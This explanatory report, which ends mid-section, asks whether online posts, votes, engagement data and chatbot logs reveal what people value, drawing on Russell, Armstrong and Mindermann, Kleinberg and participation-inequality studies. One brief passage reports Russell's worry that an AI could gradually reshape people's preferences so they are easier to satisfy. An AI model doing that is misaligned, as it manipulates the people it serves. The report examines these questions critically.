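# Are records of everyday online conversation good evidence of what people value?

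## What online conversation records contain and what "value" means

Online conversation records consist of posts and comments, the votes and likes that readers give them, and messages to chatbots. Companies train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on these records, and some researchers hope that the systems could learn from them what people value. That depends on whether people's writing and clicks reflect what they care about. Platforms complicate this relationship by influencing who sees a comment and what its writer gets in return.

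In an invented but ordinary case, a town council proposes to replace the parking spaces on the high street with a cycle lane, and someone posts the plan on the town's discussion forum. By midnight the thread has 340 comments. A woman named Ruth has written "Cyclists are parasites. Let them walk", and 210 readers have upvoted her comment. A man has replied that drivers like her will kill a child one day. An observer who saw only the thread might conclude that Ruth puts her own convenience above other people's safety, and that most of the town agrees with her.

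Both conclusions could be wrong. Ruth's mother uses a walking frame, which a cyclist clipped that afternoon, and she can reach the pharmacy only if Ruth parks outside it. Ruth has also noticed that blunt comments get more votes than careful ones. Most people who read the thread wrote nothing. In the morning Ruth might delete her comment or stand by all of it, and nobody could tell from the thread which she would do.

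### Three kinds of record

The text of Ruth's comment is the most familiar kind of record. AI developers get such text by crawling (copying public web pages with an automated program) or by paying the platform. The best-known seller is Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums with about 130 million daily users. In February 2024 it agreed to let Google train AI models on its posts. Hamilton's *Reddit strikes $60 million deal allowing Google to train AI models* puts the deal's value at roughly $60 million, and The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content* gives that as a yearly sum. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with Reddit in May 2024. Their joint announcement (OpenAI, 2024) describes showing Reddit content in ChatGPT and does not mention training, but Quartz (2026) reported that the agreement also allows training.

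These arrangements are now in doubt. Reddit's early contracts ran for two to three years and were worth $203.0 million in total, according to mythos.one, a personal website that summarizes the company's filings in *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*. Reddit has announced no renewals. Its shares fell 21% after it reported its results for the second quarter of 2026 without announcing a new licensing deal, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Reddit has discussed cutting off Google's access for AI, and it has sued the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity over scraping. It also plans to test a mode that admits only logged-in users, partly to keep AI companies from copying its pages, according to Vargas (2026), *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*. Licensing is a small part of Reddit's business. The revenue line that includes it came to $48 million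 out of $895 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*. So the conversations a model learns from depend partly on licensing contracts, which have little to do with whose values the conversations express.

Ruth's 210 upvotes record her readers' reactions. Engagement means measured reactions to content, such as likes, shares, replies and viewing time. Anyone who copies the thread can also copy its visible vote count. Google's agreement with Reddit may go further. Google wrote in *An expanded partnership with Reddit* that Reddit's Data API, an interface through which programs request content in a regular format, would supply "enhanced signals" along with the posts. Google did not specify the signals, though votes are an obvious candidate. Clicks and viewing time usually stay with the platform, which uses them for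 engagement-based ranking, ordering each user's feed by the predicted chance that the user will react to each post. Some companies, including Google and Meta, run both large platforms and AI laboratories, so they already have this private record.

The remaining kind of record is conversation with chatbots. Suppose that Ruth asks a chatbot to help her write to the council. She explains about the pharmacy, asks for a polite tone, and wonders whether the council could keep two disabled bays beside the cycle lane. Her neighbours can't see the exchange or vote on it. The company that runs the chatbot receives the conversation as she types it, so it needs neither a crawler nor a licence from a platform. Whether it may train on the conversation depends on its terms and on Ruth's privacy settings. An observer who read this exchange would form a very different idea of Ruth from one who read her comment,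 though both would be relying on her own words.

### Values and preferences

*Human-Compatible AI*, by Gardels, reproduces a passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell separates two common uses of the word "value". In ordinary speech, values are what a person uses to resolve moral dilemmas. In economics and AI research, value is close to utility, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". Russell wants machines to learn about value in this second sense, which he prefers to call "preferences". The difference matters for reading conversation records because even decent evidence of a preference, such as a click on a pizza advertisement, can be poor evidence of how someone wants to live.

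This report distinguishes three meanings of "what people value". A person's *considered values* are what they would endorse as important after reflection and with relevant information. A *stated preference* is what someone says they want when asked. A *revealed preference* is a want that an observer infers from someone's actions, such as clicking, posting or voting.

Ruth's night shows how revealed preferences, stated preferences and considered values can differ. At twenty to one she opens the forum app to check a single reply. The app shows her another argument about cyclists, then a video of a near miss at a junction, then more videos, and she watches until two. The revealed preference a ranking system would infer is for more near-miss videos. When asked the next day, she says she wants local news and less anger. This stated preference may be candid, or it may be the respectable answer.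 If she thought it through, knowing that the videos had ruined her sleep and made her dread the walk to the pharmacy, she might decide that her mother's independence and her own rest matter far more than what she watched or what she said she wanted. She might also decide that some of the anger was worth having, since it got her to write to the council. Her considered values could therefore differ from both her survey answer and her viewing history. An observer who treats her viewing history as a guide to what she wants must assume something about how well she pursues her own ends at one in the morning.

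Ranking by engagement also differs from ranking by stated values on real feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let users of X (formerly Twitter) say which values they wanted more or less of, then reordered the users' own feeds to match. Across 188 reordered feeds, the new order had an average Kendall's tau of 0.06 with the platform's order, which means the two were almost unrelated. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. Ranking by predicted reactions therefore failed to reproduce, even roughly, the order that people's stated priorities implied. The low tau alone does not show that people were better off with the new feed, because a random shuffle would also score near zero.

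The researchers described those priorities using a list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose scheme appears throughout research on values in text. Schwartz defined basic values as goals that hold across situations and act as "guiding principles in the life of a person or group" (quoted in *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). His original theory has ten values, drawn from a 56-item questionnaire answered by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. The refined theory has nineteen.

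| Group | Ten-value version | Nineteen-value version |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement, dominance, resources, face (one's public image) |
| Conservation (of order and custom) | Security, tradition, conformity | Personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, conformity to others' expectations, humility |
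| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Caring, dependability, concern for all people, care for nature, tolerance |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values have compatible motives and opposite ones, such as achievement and caring, conflict. Nearly everyone gives some weight to nearly every value, so a person's profile describes their priorities among them. A score on Schwartz's questionnaire is still a stated preference, although a broad and well-tested one.

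Spotting these values in a post takes judgment. Epstein and colleagues describe a post with the message that not all disabilities are visible. Every rater saw strong concern for all people in it and none saw tradition, but they disagreed substantially over whether it expressed humility.

### How conversation becomes training material

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot. The model learns to predict each next piece of text in a large collection, usually a word or part of a word. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is one half, and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty. A model trained on many threads like Ruth's therefore learns which replies tend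 to follow which remarks. The penalty for predicting an insult is calculated the same way whether or not the writer meant it. Developers sometimes continue this next-word training on new text after the first stage, which is called continual pretraining.

Fine-tuning follows pretraining and is much smaller in scale. A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with a good answer, a rude one, or more questions. Developers change this behaviour by training the model on examples of what they want, such as requests paired with helpful replies. The examples can come from paid writers, other models, or stored conversations with users. The people who pick them decide which of the many voices in the pretraining text the model will usually use.

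Preference data consist of pairs of responses with a label for the preferred one. In curated preference data, recruited people (or a model) compare two responses to the same request under written instructions, for instance to favour the more honest answer. Forum votes are a cheaper source. If two comments answer the same post and one has 210 votes while the other has 12, a developer can label the first as preferred. The voters had no instructions, and they may have been rewarding accuracy, wit or loyalty to their side.

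A reward model is trained on such comparisons to read a request and a response and give the response a single score, *r*. The usual method assumes that the chance of people preferring response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that people should prefer A about 88% of the time. Developers train the reward model until its scores fit the labels, then use it to score a language model's responses and train the language model towards those that score well. The scores don't record the reasons behind the original choices. If voters liked Ruth's comment because it was blunt, the language model learns to be blunt.

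### The case for using the records

The most obvious argument for using online conversation as evidence is how much of it there is. By Reddit's own count, its users had written more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments by the end of 2023, and that year they added 7.5 million comments a day. The study behind Schwartz's nineteen values asked 6,059 people in ten countries 57 questions each, for a total of about 345,000 answers. Reddit's users wrote roughly that many comments every 66 minutes. A comment is much harder to interpret than a questionnaire answer, but a collection this large contains enough material on rare problems and small communities to make studying them possible.

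Most online conversation is also unprompted. A survey respondent answers a question the researcher chose, in the researcher's terms, knowing that a researcher will read the answer. Ruth wrote about parking because it was on her mind, and what people bring up unasked is a clue to what they care about. Her own words can also express distinctions that a rating scale would miss. She objects to losing the spaces outside the pharmacy but might not mind losing the rest. However, people who write freely also joke and exaggerate.

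The strongest argument for using these records is probably that they cover so many specific situations. A questionnaire can establish that someone ranks caring above achievement, but it won't cover whether to lend money to a brother who has already failed to repay it twice, or what a town owes to people who can't walk far when it redesigns a street. People discuss such cases online every day, with the details that make them hard, and other people answer with reasons. An AI system that advises people will face far more of these situations than any survey could list.

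### One person or a whole population

"What people value" can refer to each person separately or to a population as a whole, and a record may be good evidence of one but not the other. Russell starts with individuals, proposing that machines should learn to predict, "for each person, which life that person would prefer", while remaining uncertain about the prediction. He adds that a choice affecting many people with conflicting preferences requires trade-offs, whoever makes it. The cycle lane is such a choice, so the council needs to know what the town as a whole values.

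Researchers have tried to use Reddit to study the values of both individuals and groups, as Epstein and colleagues describe. Van Der Meer and colleagues (2023) built value profiles of individual users from 11.4 million comments by 19,000 people, and found that differences between two users' profiles were associated with disagreement between them. Borenstein and colleagues (2024) found that expressions of tradition in Reddit posts correlated with how conservative US states are. These results suggest that the text contains some information about values, but they do not establish that a given user would recognise their own profile, or that a state's Reddit users represent its residents.

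The two uses fail in different ways. To learn what Ruth values, an observer needs enough of her writing, from enough moods and settings, to tell her lasting priorities from a passing reaction. Thousands of comments by her neighbours help little. For the town, misreading single comments matters less if the mistakes are independent and lean in no particular direction. They then largely cancel, and the error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of comments. But more comments do not reduce the error that arises when some groups comment more than others. If the town is evenly split on the cycle lane and opponents comment twice as often as supporters, two-thirds of the comments will oppose the lane, whether the thread has 340 comments or 340,000.

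## Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

Stuart Russell proposes that machines should learn what people want mainly by watching how people behave. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) sets out three principles, which a reader's summary, *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, quotes in full. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior".

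Behaviour here includes much more than clicks and purchases. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts choices, inaction, commands, requests, guidance, permissions, artefacts and social structures. Ruth's comment, her late-night viewing and her letter to the council would all count. In a passage that *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reproduces, Russell also notes the abundance of written and filmed information about people doing things and other people reacting, which is the kind of material that forums hold. He expects machines to build models of human preferences from it. He thinks a separate model for each person is feasible because, as he says in the passage that Gardels reprints, Facebook already maintains more than two billion individual profiles.

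The formal version of the proposal is an "assistance game" between a person and a robot, in which the robot's job is to get the person what she wants, though only she knows what that is. The robot assigns probabilities to what she might want and revises them as she acts. Because she knows the robot is there, she can teach it, and because it is uncertain, it has reason to ask her questions and to let her switch it off. A forum thread lacks most of this. Ruth was not trying to teach an AI system anything when she called cyclists parasites, and no system asked her what she meant. She had adapted her behaviour to the votes instead. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes this as a general habit, in which people change what they do according to their best guess about how a system works.

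Russell knows that behaviour can mislead. If someone loses a game of chess, a machine that assumed people are perfectly rational might conclude that the loser wanted to lose. He therefore wants machines to consider how people actually think, including how they go wrong, but it is hard to see where a machine would learn this.

### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't work out what a person values from behaviour alone. They split a person into two parts. The goal, *R*, assigns a score to each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns that goal into action, with all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. Together they produce a policy, π = *p*(*R*), which is what the person would do in every situation. An observer who sees only π has to infer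 *R* from it.

Armstrong and Mindermann then consider the easiest case, in which the observer already knows π perfectly. Even this observer cannot rule out any goal, because for every goal there is some planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour. For example, a planner could ignore the goal and always output π.

That planner is contrived, but a more troubling one exists. Suppose the pair (*p*, *R*) correctly describes a person's planner and her goal. Under the reversed goal, −*R*, she wants to avoid everything she wanted under *R*. The reversed planner, −*p*, does for any goal what *p* would do for the opposite goal. The two reversals cancel, so (−*p*, −*R*) predicts exactly the same acts as (*p*, *R*). For example, a chess player who wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose but consistently chooses moves that help her win.

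The formula that developers use to train reward models has this symmetry too. It is a case of "Boltzmann rationality", which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes as the most common model of imperfect choice. In this model, the chance that a person chooses an option is proportional to e^(β*U), where *U* is how much she values the option and β is how reliably she picks what she values. Suppose Ruth chooses a blunt wording over a careful one 88% of the time. If β = 1, she values the blunt wording two points more. If β = −1, she values it two points *less* and usually picks the option she values less. Both explanations fit her choices equally well, because the prediction depends only on the product β*U. The assumption that β is positive is surely sensible, but developers make it before they look at any data.

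A learner that prefers the simplest explanation still cannot tell a goal from its opposite, even though the second story seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and goal. The reversed pair needs little more than two extra minus signs, so its program is about as long as the original's.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may lead us to the wrong one, because some silly explanations are simpler than the right one. One is that she wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. Another is that she wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she is doing. Neither needs much beyond a description of how she acts. A believable account needs much more detail. In experiments on anchoring, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would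 pay for goods. A believable account has to include how large this bias is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about opposite goals, assuming a reasonable programming language (someone could rig a language so that the right answer had the shortest program). They conjecture that believable accounts are more complex, and support this with qualitative arguments. But the proof is enough to show that we can't rely on watching people closely and preferring simple explanations to reveal what they want.

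### Assumptions about human error

Yet people work out what others want all the time, and they often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that these beliefs did not come from observation alone.

Their example is a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat her only with four tens. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident play that he has the four tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. An observer might be able to tell which goal she has by learning how she reached the decision, or by seeing what she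 does when she knows Bob's cards, although the second method already assumes a lot about how people work.

To make such assumptions precise enough for a machine, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour "resource rationality", which treats many human errors as the result of using limited time, memory and attention reasonably well. People act out of habit because planning takes time and effort, and they share false stories partly because checking everything would take too long. This makes the reversed planner implausible, since finding the best action only to avoid it saves no effort. Resource rationality also gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer, so Ruth's letter would count for more than her comment.

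Armstrong and Mindermann considered an earlier form of this idea. They thought it might work in theory but would be extremely difficult to apply, and they said it wrongly assumed that human goals are roughly evolution's goals. The objection about evolution seems weaker against a researcher who adopts resource rationality as a starting assumption. That researcher still accepts the central point that the assumption has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that their approach "may avoid" the problem.

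Once some assumptions are in place, some kinds of behaviour reveal more than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds that decisions made under uncertainty can reveal more about preferences than obvious ones, even when people decide imperfectly. For example, a forum moderator's decision on a borderline insult reveals more about how he weighs free speech against civility than his decision to delete a death threat.

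In practice, people can easily reject the idea that Ruth secretly wants her mother stranded. They disagree about how much of her comment to attribute to a bad afternoon, to the votes, and to her beliefs about cyclists. People are fairly good at making such allowances for their friends, but it is much less clear that they share assumptions about how a voting system affects what a stranger writes.

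### How engagement can rise while benefit falls

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) make one assumption about error and work out what happens to a platform that ignores it. The platform's only aim is to benefit its users, but all it can observe is how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl, which would be fine if it held salad, but the guest was hoping that someone would take the crisps away.

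In the model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self ("system 1") reacts to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective self ("system 2") decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
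- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which they call "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of these costs *W* and brings nothing. The expected number of items viewed, *T*, and the expected net benefit, *S*, are therefore:

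*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *S* would be negative, the reflective self anticipates this and the user never opens the app. The table shows worked cases for *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items viewed (*T*) | Net benefit (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
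| Hooks the impulsive self | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Hooks it as much as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both double viewing, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other halves it. A platform that sees only average session length cannot tell them apart. If the platform can change only *p*, engagement peaks when the user gets no benefit from the visit. Until then, the user keeps coming back, and a more compulsive feed keeps them longer. If the feed becomes any more compulsive after that, the user quits, and the platform sees engagement collapse suddenly after a steady rise.

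Ruth's night fits the pattern: her reflective self was probably done once she had read the reply she came for.

Engagement can still be a useful measure. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform's content is all roughly equal in value and none of it is very moreish, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. In another of their examples, more compulsive content is also more enjoyable, so engagement and benefit rise together at first and then diverge. The platform needs to know which situation it is in, and they suggest using surveys to check. If people report less satisfaction after longer sessions, the platform should rely less on viewing time.

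The model is theoretical and concerns viewing rather than posting. Real feeds, such as the reordered X feeds, do show gaps between what users engage with and what they say they want, but a gap alone doesn't show which of the two better reflects their values. Kleinberg and colleagues favour users' reflective preferences. That choice is reasonable, but it is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann meant.

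### How much a hostile post reveals

Posting raises the same problem, and a little probability makes its size clear. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Ruth does or does not value hostility, in the sense that she would, on reflection, endorse treating opponents with contempt. (All the numbers here are invented.) If she does, the chance that a given post of hers is hostile is 60%. If she doesn't, it is 10%, since anyone can lose their temper. The observer then reads one hostile post. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she values hostility is now

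0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

Now suppose that the forum rewards hostility with votes, and that people who don't value it have noticed. Their chance of writing a hostile post rises from 10% to 40%, while the other figure stays at 60%. The same post now gives

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60

That is not much higher than the 50% the observer started with. Ruth's words are the same in both cases, but the chance that someone without hostile values would have written them is different. Rewards can also make a hostile post stronger evidence. If strict moderators cut the two rates to 30% and 1%, a hostile post that got through would raise the probability that its writer has hostile values to 97%.

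Reading more of Ruth's posts can make an observer who overlooks the forum's rewards more confident in the wrong conclusion. Suppose that she does not value hostility, but the rewards lead her to make four of every ten posts hostile. The observer still assumes that 60% of her posts would be hostile if she valued hostility and 10% if she did not. Each hostile post therefore multiplies the odds that she values hostility by 6 (0.6/0.1), and each mild one multiplies them by 4/9 (0.4/0.9). If the observer starts with even odds, they reach about 10 to 1, or 91%, after ten posts and about 100,000 to 1 after fifty.

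An observer who used the correct rates, 60% and 40%, would do much better. Ten posts would bring the probability down to 31%, and fifty to under 2%. A long record therefore helps, but only if the observer already knows how strongly the forum rewards hostility. The observer can't work that out from her posts if she wrote them all under the same reward. More posts would only give a more precise estimate of the share that are hostile, 40%, which could mean that she has no taste for hostility and the reward is strong, or that she has a moderate taste for it and there is no reward. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds even when their observer has perfect knowledge of behaviour.

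It would help to see how people post when the reward changes. If Ruth writes mildly where nobody can vote, or if the whole forum becomes milder when it hides its vote counts, the observer learns something about how much votes affect what people post. Researchers have some evidence of this kind, and anyone who wants to infer values from posts needs it at least as much as they need more posts.

### Which preferences should count

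Even if an observer could remove the influence of the votes and the bad afternoon, they would still have to decide which of Ruth's preferences to look for. Philosophers and economists have given several answers.

The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, separates actual preferences, which people show in their choices and statements, from informed preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts. If Ruth would have put the phone down had she known what the videos would do to her sleep, her informed preference was for sleep. The philosopher Richard Brandt required more than knowledge. He considered a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Ruth may already know that most cyclists are careful around pedestrians, but her contempt for cyclists might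 fade only after she had pictured that care many times.

Harry Frankfurt looked instead at the desires people have about their own desires. In his best-known example, an unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants the craving not to move him to act. On this view, the important question about Ruth at half past one is whether she wants to be someone who watches these videos. She can answer that without a full set of facts. People often volunteer such answers online, as when they write that they wish they could stop arguing with strangers, which gives a written record an advantage over a viewing history. The usual objection is that a desire about one's desires can be just as ill-informed or conventional as any other.

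Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) applies to humanity as a whole. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, to the extent that those wishes agreed. It is the most demanding of the four accounts and the furthest from what forums record.

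The idea of considered values is closest to Harsanyi's and Brandt's accounts, since it requires both information and reflection. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out a well-known weakness of these accounts: informed preferences can still be self-harming or unethical, and finding them means applying a "corrective lens or filter" to the preferences people actually show. Someone has to choose that filter, and each of the four accounts needs a different one.

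Preferences also change with experience. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average of the two. He worries, too, that a machine could gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. If Ruth had come to enjoy contempt through years on the forum, her later posts might be accurate evidence of a preference that the forum had created.

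### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that trying to infer people's preferences is the wrong aim, because people construct preferences from their reasons and values as they go. A preference ranks one option above another without explaining why, so it is a poor guide to what the person would want in a new situation.

One proposal is to model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where she can, and then acts. Ruth's comment might have scored well on honesty and attention and badly on kindness. Votes could change the weight she gives to attention in one setting without changing what she thinks kindness is. An observer who infers a single score for "what Ruth prefers" would miss that distinction.

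People sometimes can't weigh their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. The person may find neither option better, without finding them equal. A model that gives each option a single number can't represent this, and would infer a preference where none exists.

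They propose instead that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, which means respecting its user's values, admitting when a choice is hard, and refusing to help with harm to others. They argue that developers already do something like this. When paid raters compare two responses, they mostly judge which is more helpful or truthful, not which they would personally enjoy, so their ratings are evidence about a standard.

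This is a convincing argument against treating raw preferences as the final target. But a good assistant must still infer what each user wants, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. People would also have to agree on the standards, which could be as hard as adding up their preferences.

Online conversation may also be useful for learning what people mean by words such as "fair". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that decisions alone may provide too little information about concepts such as helpfulness and honesty, and that language models seem to learn much of the meaning of such words from human text. In a thread about a cycle lane, people call things fair, selfish and dangerous hundreds of times, and often give a reason. A model could learn from the thread why someone might think a disabled bay outside a pharmacy is fair, even if the votes had distorted every indication of how many people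 in the town agree.

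## Who writes online and who stays silent

Most people in Ruth's town wrote nothing about the cycle lane. Some have no internet connection, some never joined the forum, and some read the thread without replying. Their views are missing from the record, and how much that matters depends on how much they differ from the views of the people who wrote.

### From a population to its posters

The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026 (ITU, 2026). People in poorer countries and rural areas are more likely to be among the other 2 billion. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries (王, 2026, *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, Xinhua). In cities 82% of people are online, compared with 63% in the countryside.

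People who are online also choose which platforms to use, and the platforms with the most text are not the most popular. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025) reports that 84% of US adults surveyed that year said they ever used YouTube and 71% Facebook, compared with 26% for Reddit and 21% for X.

Many social media users don't post. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports a survey of 7,533 adults by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. It found that 89% of adult internet users were on social media, but only 49% of those users posted, shared or commented. So about 44% of adult internet users contribute anything, and the share who write their own words must be lower, since sharing someone else's video counts. The proportion of social media users who posted, shared or commented was 61% in 2024, though Ofcom calls the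 decline indicative because it changed its method. Some of the people Ofcom interviewed had stopped posting, and others had moved to posts that soon disappear. About half of adults worried that their posts could cause them problems later.

Even more people stay silent about politics. In a survey before the 2020 election, 70% of US social media users said they never or rarely posted or shared about political or social issues, including four in ten who said they never did (Pew Research Center, *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share*). This silence doesn't imply a lack of interest. In February 2025, half of US users said social media was important to them for finding people who shared their views, while fewer said it was important for expressing their own (Pew Research Center, 2025).

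### How few people write most of the text

Among those who do post, a small share of users writes most of the content, a pattern researchers call participation inequality. The best-known version is the "90-9-1" rule from 2006, which holds that 90% of users only read, 9% contribute now and then, and 1% write most of what appears. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) points out that nobody had tested the rule rigorously.

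Kim and Noh analysed 260 million comments that 6.2 million users wrote on Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator, between 2008 and 2020. Pew Research Center counted the tweets of a representative sample of US adults on Twitter in summer 2021, and Gutelle (2024) reports a similar Pew study of TikTok. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) covers Community Notes, which lets X users write corrections to other people's posts.

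| Platform | People counted | Most active group | Share of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | US adult users | Top 25% | 97% of tweets |
| TikTok, 2023 | US adult users | Top 25% | 98% of videos |
| Community Notes on X | People who wrote notes | Top 10% | 58% of notes |
| Naver News, 2008–2020 | People who commented | Top 10% | 50% of comments |

Activity looks much more evenly spread on Naver than on Twitter, but much of the difference probably comes from whom each study counted (second column). Kim and Noh counted only people who had commented, while Pew counted all users. About half of the TikTok users in Pew's study had never posted, according to Axios' *Only half of TikTok users actually post on the platform, report finds* (2024), so the top quarter of users is about half of everyone who posts. Kim and Noh's figures would have been far more lopsided if they had included Naver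 readers who never commented. By their account, 87% of South Koreans rely on Naver for online news, so even over thirteen years the commenters were perhaps one in six or seven of its readers.

Kim and Noh also found that inequality was highest on political stories, rose with a story's popularity, and spiked during presidential elections. An observer who wants to know what a country thinks will naturally turn to popular political stories at election time, which is when the fewest people do most of the talking. (The heaviest commenters were also more hostile than the rest.)

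*Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues, 2026) measured how unevenly users posted and attracted reactions in each five-day window of eight collections of posts from X, YouTube and the lightly moderated network Gab. Inequality stayed broadly stable over time within each platform. Reactions were more consistently concentrated on a few users than posts were, so votes and likes probably don't offset the imbalance among writers. Pecile and colleagues conclude that the inequality comes from structural constraints, such as limited attention, and doubt that redesigning a platform would remove it. They may be right, but stability on existing platforms is weak evidence about designs that nobody has tried.

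### Political posting and partisan hostility

Counts of posts can't show what silent people think. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) instead uses the American National Election Studies, a survey that samples US citizens by address and so reaches people who never post. The survey's post-election rounds had 7,449 respondents in 2020 and 4,964 in 2024.

The average number of social media platforms each person used fell slightly, from 2.69 to 2.61, though the margins of error overlap. The share of people who used no platform rose more clearly, by about 12 percentage points among those aged 65 and over and 7 points among those under 30. Facebook, YouTube and X lost users, while Reddit and TikTok gained some. Of the major platforms, Reddit and X had the most heavily male and most highly educated user bases, which matters for anyone who uses their text as evidence of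 what the public thinks.

Törnberg then calculates the partisan balance of X with each user counted once, with users weighted by how often they visit, and with users weighted by how often they say they post about politics (from 20 for several times a day to 0 for never). When weighted by posting, Democratic voters led by about 45 points in 2020, while Republican voters had a modest lead in 2024, a swing of roughly 50 points. Yet X's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024. Many Democrats had kept visiting but stopped posting. The national popular vote moved by only about six points between the two elections, so an observer who tracked public opinion through political posts on X would have greatly overestimated the swing.

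Posting about politics also rises with dislike of the other party. The survey asks people to rate how warmly they feel towards each party from 0 to 100. Törnberg measures "affective polarization" as the gap between the two ratings, so someone who gives her own party 80 and the other 10 scores 70. On both Facebook and X, people with larger gaps posted about politics more often, and those with mild or mixed feelings about the parties posted least. People posted less in 2024 than in 2020, but the link with polarization grew steeper, especially on X.

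These are people's own estimates of how often they post, which Törnberg converts to rough numbers. The study is descriptive, so it can't show whether hostility makes people post or the reverse. Either way, the people who write about politics are an unusually partisan sample of those who read about it.

### An experiment on who speaks

In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) observed who wrote and who stayed silent in political discussions on Reddit, which a national survey can't do. They recruited 520 Americans through advertisements on the site and assigned them to six new private forums of about 87 people each. Over four weeks in June and July 2024, they posted 20 political statements in every forum, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, and invited discussion. Participants completed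 surveys before and after the experiment and at the end of each week, so the researchers also had the opinions of people who never wrote anything, which platform data almost never include.

331 people wrote 5,819 comments. The average commenter wrote about 17 and the busiest wrote 114. The other 189 people wrote nothing. Some of them also ignored the weekly surveys, and the researchers left them out of the analysis because they had probably lost interest in the whole study.

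Oswald and colleagues analysed separately whether people commented at all and how much the commenters wrote. Silent members were more likely to see their group as toxic and polarized, and less likely to find it respectful or knowledgeable. Demographic characteristics did not significantly predict who stayed silent. Among people who did comment, those with such negative impressions of the group wrote more. Men wrote more than women, and people wrote more if they were interested in politics, usually commented online, or felt that their opinions were far from the group's.

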